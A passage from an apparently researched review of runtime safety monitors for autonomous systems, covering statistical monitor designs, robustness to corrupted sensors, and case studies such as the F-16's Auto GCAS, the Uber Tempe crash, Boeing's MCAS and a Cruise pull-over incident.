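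Which assumptions matter depends on what the vehicle has detected. If it has detected an obstacle, the distance to it must be accurate, and if it has detected none, it must not have missed one. The proposal combines the assumptions in a logical formula that is meant to reflect this, but the printed formula swaps two of them. Even a monitor that implemented it perfectly would wrongly check for missed obstacles when one has been detected and for false detections when none has.

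In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) tested a simpler version on 194 simulated missions, some of which involved a stuck fin. One monitor estimated the probability that the vehicle was in a state the proof covered, and another estimated the probability that it was moving as the model predicted. The overall confidence was the product of the two, so 0.9 and 0.8 would give 0.72. When either assumption failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so the assumptions were worth monitoring.

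Each monitor's score is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen safe case a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The combined monitor scored 0.82 and its two parts scored 0.80 and 0.66, so combining them improved only slightly on the better part. In a second test, with a simulated car climbing a hill, the combined monitor scored 0.78, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 for its parts.

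Overconfidence is the more serious problem. In the hill test, the combined monitor overstated the probability of safety in some confidence ranges by an average of up to 18 percentage points, and tuning it to be more cautious hardly helped. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning rather than for final decisions.

### Alarms with a limited false-alarm rate

A monitor can collect evidence against a safety certificate and raise an alarm when there is enough, instead of estimating a probability. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this for certificates learned from data. Such a certificate gives each state a danger score, which is at least 1 outside the safe region. If the score never rises on average from one step to the next, a machine that starts with a score of 0.05 has at most a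 5% chance of ever leaving the safe region. A change in the surroundings may make the score rise on average, which invalidates the certificate.

The monitor in effect bets that the score will rise. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and sets each stake based on the score's recent changes. With a stake of 2, a rise of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.1 and a fall of 0.05 multiplies it by 0.9. If the certificate is valid, the bets are not profitable on average, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. If the monitor raises an alarm at 20 units, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% per run, even though the monitor checks at every step.

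Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. They rotated the direction of its commands or pushed its hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. Without the monitor, 83 of 180 runs (46.1%) were unsafe. The researchers also varied how much evidence the monitor required early in a run:

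| Early evidence required | Limit on false alarms | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| More than usual | 10% | 36.1% |
| The usual amount | 10% | 22.2% |
| Less than usual | 27% | 10.6% |

The best safety result therefore comes with the weakest limit on false alarms, although no fault-free run raised one. Most of the remaining failures happened too fast for the monitor to catch. In some, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence.

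An alarm also means only that the certificate is probably wrong, not that harm is near. In one of the simpler simulations, a disturbance made the certificate invalid and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but the system never left its safe region. These alarms were statistically correct, but if each had triggered a stop, every stop would have been unnecessary.

Other researchers limit missed alarms instead. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) bounds the share of failures a monitor misses by the sum of a chosen tolerance, a small term that shrinks as engineers collect more calibration data, and the total variation distance between conditions during calibration and in service. The guarantee is therefore weaker in unfamiliar surroundings. With a tolerance of 5%, 99 calibration examples and a distance of 0.2, the monitor may miss up to 26% of failures.

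### When the measurements are wrong

All these methods allow for noise but assume that the sensors work and that nobody has tampered with their readings. A broken sensor or an attacker can produce readings that follow no known distribution. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) studies this problem in a simulated mobile phone network, where learned software shares the load between cells and a monitor prevents overload. Some of the monitor's measurements come from customers' phones, which an attacker might control.

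If up to q measurement channels may be wrong, the monitor must be able to determine whether the system is safe after losing any 2q of them. The factor of two is needed because wrong channels can agree with each other. If one of three thermometers is wrong, the monitor can rely on the two that agree, but if two of four are wrong and give the same reading, it can't tell which pair is right.

The simulated network has six cells, each with a channel fed by phones, and two trusted counters inside the base stations. It can tolerate one corrupted channel. Adding a third trusted counter lets it tolerate corruption in all six phone channels, because the three counters are enough to determine the load without any phones. The counters' positions have to be calculated, since in one comparison two neighbouring counters worked better than two placed far apart.

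The monitor can also tolerate more corrupted channels if it needs less information. The original network can tolerate two corrupted channels instead of one if the monitor only has to protect one particular cell, and three if it only has to limit the total load.

When too many channels are corrupted, a safe state and an overloaded one can produce identical readings, so δ is 0. Al-Eryani compared several monitors in this situation, on a scale where a load deviation above 1 means overload. A monitor that used a single plausible estimate of the state never intervened, and the deviation reached 52.9. A monitor that acted on the worst state consistent with the readings switched to the backup in time to keep the deviation below 0.6.

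That safety result assumes measurements without noise. With noise, it holds only as long as the true state remains among those the monitor considers. The attacker can still force the network onto its backup at will. Someone who corrupted enough sensors on a delivery robot with the same kind of monitor could make it stop in the corridor at any time, but could not make it drive into anyone.

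## What have trials, deployments and accidents shown?

Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, has the best-documented record of saving lives of any safety monitor. Its most famous rescue was on 5 May 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, when a student pilot passed out over Arizona. He was flying at more than 400 knots and turning at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity).

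According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft then fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. At 12,500 feet the instructor ordered the student to recover, then did so again at 11,000, and was yelling by 9,000. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of this third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

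### A budget of 1.5 seconds

Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map, and its designers accept a 5 g pull-up that begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that earlier designers had defined a premature intervention by height above the ground instead of time. In 1.5 seconds, an aircraft descends about 1,350 feet in a dive like the student's, which averaged at least 900 feet per second, but only 150 feet in a gentle descent at 100 feet per second. A fixed margin of 1,350 feet would have made the system useless for low flying.

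Those 1.5 seconds also have to cover every error in the terrain map, the navigation and the model of the pull-up. If the errors together needed two seconds of margin, engineers would have to choose between a monitor that intervenes early enough to annoy pilots and one that sometimes intervenes too late to prevent a crash. A more accurate map therefore lets the monitor intervene later without making it less safe. The first version, in 1984, had no map and relied on a radar altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly below and gives little warning of a ridge ahead.

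Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that testers flew the system for 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries before it entered service. If all of them succeeded, the rule of thumb from road testing gives 95% confidence that fewer than one recovery in 530 fails under similar conditions. The same flights are much weaker evidence about false alarms. By the same rule, even 141 hours without a false alarm would show only that they happen less than once every 47 hours, and a rate close to that would be far too high for a fighter squadron.

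### Why preventing collisions came third

The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to avoid collisions. Hobbs and colleagues give examples of the first two. To do no harm, the system must not pull up when a part it depends on has failed, or during aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause a collision. To avoid impeding the pilot, it must stay inactive during landings, and the pilot must be able to switch it off.

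Much of the reason for the ranking is that pilots can turn the monitor off. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of crashes into the ground, but its false alarms lead 30% of pilots to turn it off. It would then prevent only about 69% of those crashes, so a version that would prevent 90% but that every pilot leaves on would save more people.

Pilots fiercely resisted the system even though it could save their lives, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from ASASI, a society of air accident investigators. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about what had made them trust the system. The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. It also helped that the pilots had trained for the pull-up it used, and that two arrows on the display moved together as a takeover approached.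 Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

The history of warning systems supports the fifteen test pilots' view, although they are a small and unusual group and had seen the system work many times. Niedober and colleagues report that a study for the US Defense Department in 2005 and 2006 found no change in the rate of these crashes, even though the military had added numerous ground warning systems. A warning works only if the pilot is conscious and reacts correctly, and pilots often switched off systems that gave too many false alarms.

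Auto GCAS adapts to its context in a limited way. Pilots can select a mode with smaller safety buffers for low-level flying, but it gives less protection. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots may trust the system too much. A pilot who expects it to intervene may fly closer to the ground, and the arrows make that easier.

### Thirteen pilots

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), an Israeli news report from 2 December, gives the latest count of pilots and aircraft saved by Auto GCAS. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and that Israel would install it on its own F-16s. According to Aviation Week, the US Navy will also fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

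The number comes from a company that sells the system, but it is more credible than most claims about prevented accidents because Auto GCAS records every takeover and waits until almost the last moment to act. If it worked as designed, each of these pilots had at most about 1.5 seconds left to start a recovery. Some might have done so, but few would have had a second chance. A monitor that acted ten seconds earlier would intervene much more often, and nobody could tell how many of those interventions were necessary.

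The count does not include crashes the system failed to prevent. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes into the ground. Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as a design goal based on past accidents, so it is not a measured success rate.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The designers of Auto GCAS made false alarms rare by predicting the aircraft's path accurately. Uber's engineers instead tried to avoid unnecessary stops by making their test cars wait before braking. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

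The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in November 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed in this delay because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay was meant to give the software time to confirm the hazard and the operator time to take over. The operator had been looking at a phone, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

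Braking at once would probably not have prevented the collision, but it would have greatly reduced the impact speed. The car was travelling at about 43 mph, roughly 22 metres from the collision point. If the brakes had immediately slowed it at 7 m/s², the collision would have happened at about 17 mph.

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three.

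This case is mainly about permissiveness. Uber reduced unnecessary interventions by delaying all of them, including the necessary ones. Waiting gives the software more sensor readings, but a car at 43 mph travels 19 metres each second. The only remaining backup was a person, whose attention Uber did not monitor adequately. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let Volvo's system stay on.

### Automatic braking in ordinary cars

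Millions of drivers already have automatic emergency braking, a simple monitor that can override them, and on balance it works well. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group that insurers fund, found that cars with it have about half as many front-to-rear crashes as cars without it.

Automatic emergency braking also sometimes brakes when nothing is there. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into 1.7 million Hondas after 278 drivers complained of sudden braking for no apparent reason. Six of them reported collisions with minor injuries. The 278 complaints amount to about one per 6,000 cars, but most drivers who experience a brief false alarm probably never report it.

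Software updates can suddenly introduce such faults. In October 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because an update to its driver-assistance software could trigger false collision warnings or emergency braking. A communication fault between two computer chips had disrupted the car's estimates of how fast other vehicles were moving. Tesla switched off automatic braking on affected cars until a corrected version was ready, so drivers were briefly without its protection.

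These cases concern permissiveness, and the Tesla recall also concerns verifiability, because the braking depended on neural networks that process video. Regulators have begun to test for both missed and needless braking. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic braking requires cars to stop for vehicles and pedestrians, and to drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard.

Missed obstacles remain a problem for driverless cars too. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after a series of minor collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Thin objects like these can fit between the beams of a laser scanner, although the recall does not show that this caused the collisions.

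### The 737 MAX

The deadliest case of an automatic override involved MCAS, software on Boeing's 737 MAX that was only loosely a monitor. The aircraft's engines were larger and mounted further forward than on earlier versions, which changed how it handled at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing added MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that this angle was too high.

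In October 2018, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave readings 21 degrees too high. The MCAS flight-control software pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it up, and the software pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which killed 157.

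Indonesia's accident investigators found that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted activation within seconds. The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew happened to switch off the electric motor that moves the tail, and landed safely.

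Like a safety monitor, MCAS had a sensor, a trigger and an intervention that overrode the pilots. But Boeing designed it to give the aircraft the handling that certification required, not to keep it within a safe set of states, and nobody had proved that its intervention was safe in every state where it could occur. MCAS is therefore better evidence about automatic overrides in general than about verified monitors.

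The MCAS case is relevant to verifiability because the trusted base included one unchecked sensor and an untested assumption about people. It also shows why Littlewood and Rushby require a much lower probability of error for unnecessary interventions than for missed ones. MCAS had no equivalent of the rule that bars Auto GCAS from acting if a subsystem it relies on has failed.

Boeing's corrected version of MCAS compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. Comparing two sensors cannot identify the faulty one, but this is acceptable because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. For a car approaching a possible pedestrian, however, doing nothing may be dangerous.

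### Pulling over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles reported that the car travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

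When Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month, it explained that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was therefore moving out of traffic to reduce risk, which is usually sensible after a minor side impact, but the safe response in this case was to stay still.

This case concerns whether an intervention suits its context. The Toulouse group's method gives each intervention a precondition, such as locking the wheels only when the robot is stationary. The precondition for pulling over after a collision should be that nobody is under or against the car. If the sensors can't confirm this, the car should stay where it is and call for help, even if it blocks a lane. That rule would cause some unnecessary traffic jams, and it needs exceptions, for instance when the car has stopped on a railway crossing.

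Cruise's ordinary driving software made the car pull over, so this was not a failure of a separate monitor. A monitor with the same backup manoeuvre and the same wrong information about the crash would also have made the car drag the pedestrian. A monitor that checked only for collisions ahead would not have intervened, either here or when Waymo cars entered a closed freeway in 2026.

### Flights with people on board

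In trials, engineers can deliberately create dangerous situations and count how often the monitor handles them. Aerospace America reports on a trial in which pilots flew two helicopters at each other from every angle in scripted encounters. Extra software let a collision avoidance program take control of one helicopter, a Sikorsky S-76, at the right moment. One of the two programs tested was ACAS Xr, a rotorcraft version of the system whose advice Jeannin and colleagues checked. The software worked, but scripted encounters cannot show how often it would intervene needlessly in ordinary traffic.

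In 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA had a learned controller fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Two safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the controller off. DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights, so the flights provide good evidence about the controller but little about the override.

### Learning when to release a parachute

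Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, studied when a monitor should override the main controller. In their simulation, a six-rotor drone follows a planned route inside a box of permitted airspace. Without a monitor, random winds push it out of the box on about a quarter of flights. The monitor can stop the rotors and release a parachute, which ends the mission.

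The drone's distance from the edge of the box is not enough to decide when to release the parachute. A drone 5 metres from the edge and flying inwards is in less danger than one 10 metres away that is heading outwards with the wind behind it.

Lazarus and colleagues let a program learn a better rule by trial and error. The program lost 1 point for leaving the box and α points for releasing the parachute. If the monitor could decide only once, it should release the parachute when the probability of leaving the box is greater than α. If α were 0.1, the monitor would accept a risk of up to 10%. To choose α, engineers therefore have to state how many lost missions they would accept to prevent one escape.

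The program first learned to release the parachute on every flight, because its random actions during training had released it so often that few flights completed the mission. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting the training with recordings of flights under the distance rule. The final rule outperformed the distance rule across the settings they tried, but they published the results only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

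Lazarus and colleagues deliberately kept the rule simple. It adds up the drone's distances from the edge, its speeds and the wind speeds, each multiplied by a learned weight. An engineer can read such a rule, unlike a neural network, but it could still be wrong, and they left proving its safety to later work. They also tested only one short route. In their model, the parachute slows the drone's fall without affecting its sideways drift, whereas a real parachute could carry the drone out of the box.

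### When staying on the road is not enough

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tests a monitor that checks whether a command leaves the rest of the mission possible. In the simulation, a faulty planner sometimes skips checkpoints, steers towards restricted areas or wastes its budget. The table shows the results for four of the designs, each over 108 runs:

| Design | Missions completed | Faults detected | Restricted area violated |
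|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Monitor that checks the mission's current state | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Monitor that predicts the rest of the mission | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The second design could not have been expected to do much better, because it had no information about the checkpoints or the restricted areas. The third detected many faults but did not complete more missions, because it usually noticed them when the mission was already in trouble. Forecasting helped. The predicting monitor completed just over half of its missions with a forecast of one or two steps, and 72% with four steps. Longer forecasts added almost nothing.

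The researchers also replaced the planner with a neural network that had learned to drive by trial and error. The network completed 28% of 36 missions without a monitor, 25% with the driving-safety monitor and 75% with the predictive monitor.

In all 30 failures that the researchers analysed, the monitor had already activated its fallback, which slows the car and keeps it in its lane, but this was not enough. In 24 of them, the car violated one of its driving-safety limits. A monitor can guarantee safety only if its fallback works from every state the monitor allows, and this fallback did not.

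The monitor also rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it forecast. The rate did not rise steadily with longer forecasts, and the published figures are consistent with only six runs for each setting, which is too few to determine which setting interferes least.

### Counting accidents that did not happen

Accident reports are a selected sample. Investigators examined the Tempe crash in detail because someone died, but they don't examine cases where a car brakes in time to avoid a pedestrian. Suppose an automatic brake prevents 990 crashes and causes ten. The ten lead to police reports, complaints and perhaps a recall, while most of the 990 leave no record outside the car, so anyone judging the brake from published incidents would conclude that it was dangerous.

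For that reason, the cases above cannot show how often monitors fail or whether they do more harm than good, but they can show that a particular kind of failure is possible and how it comes about. One crash established that suppressing an alarm for a second can be fatal, and that would be true however many miles were driven without incident.

Researchers can estimate the benefit of automatic braking by comparing crash rates for cars with and without it, because both groups are large and ordinary crashes are common. For the F-16, they have to count individual rescues. A factory robot's monitor may stop the arm several times a day, but without further analysis nobody knows whether any of those stops prevented an injury.

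Manufacturers could better estimate how many injuries a monitor prevents, and how many of its stops are unnecessary, by recording the sensor readings and the main controller's rejected command at every intervention. Engineers could then simulate what would have happened without the monitor, much as Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with the car's automatic emergency braking switched on. The results would depend on assumptions, such as whether the person would have stepped aside.
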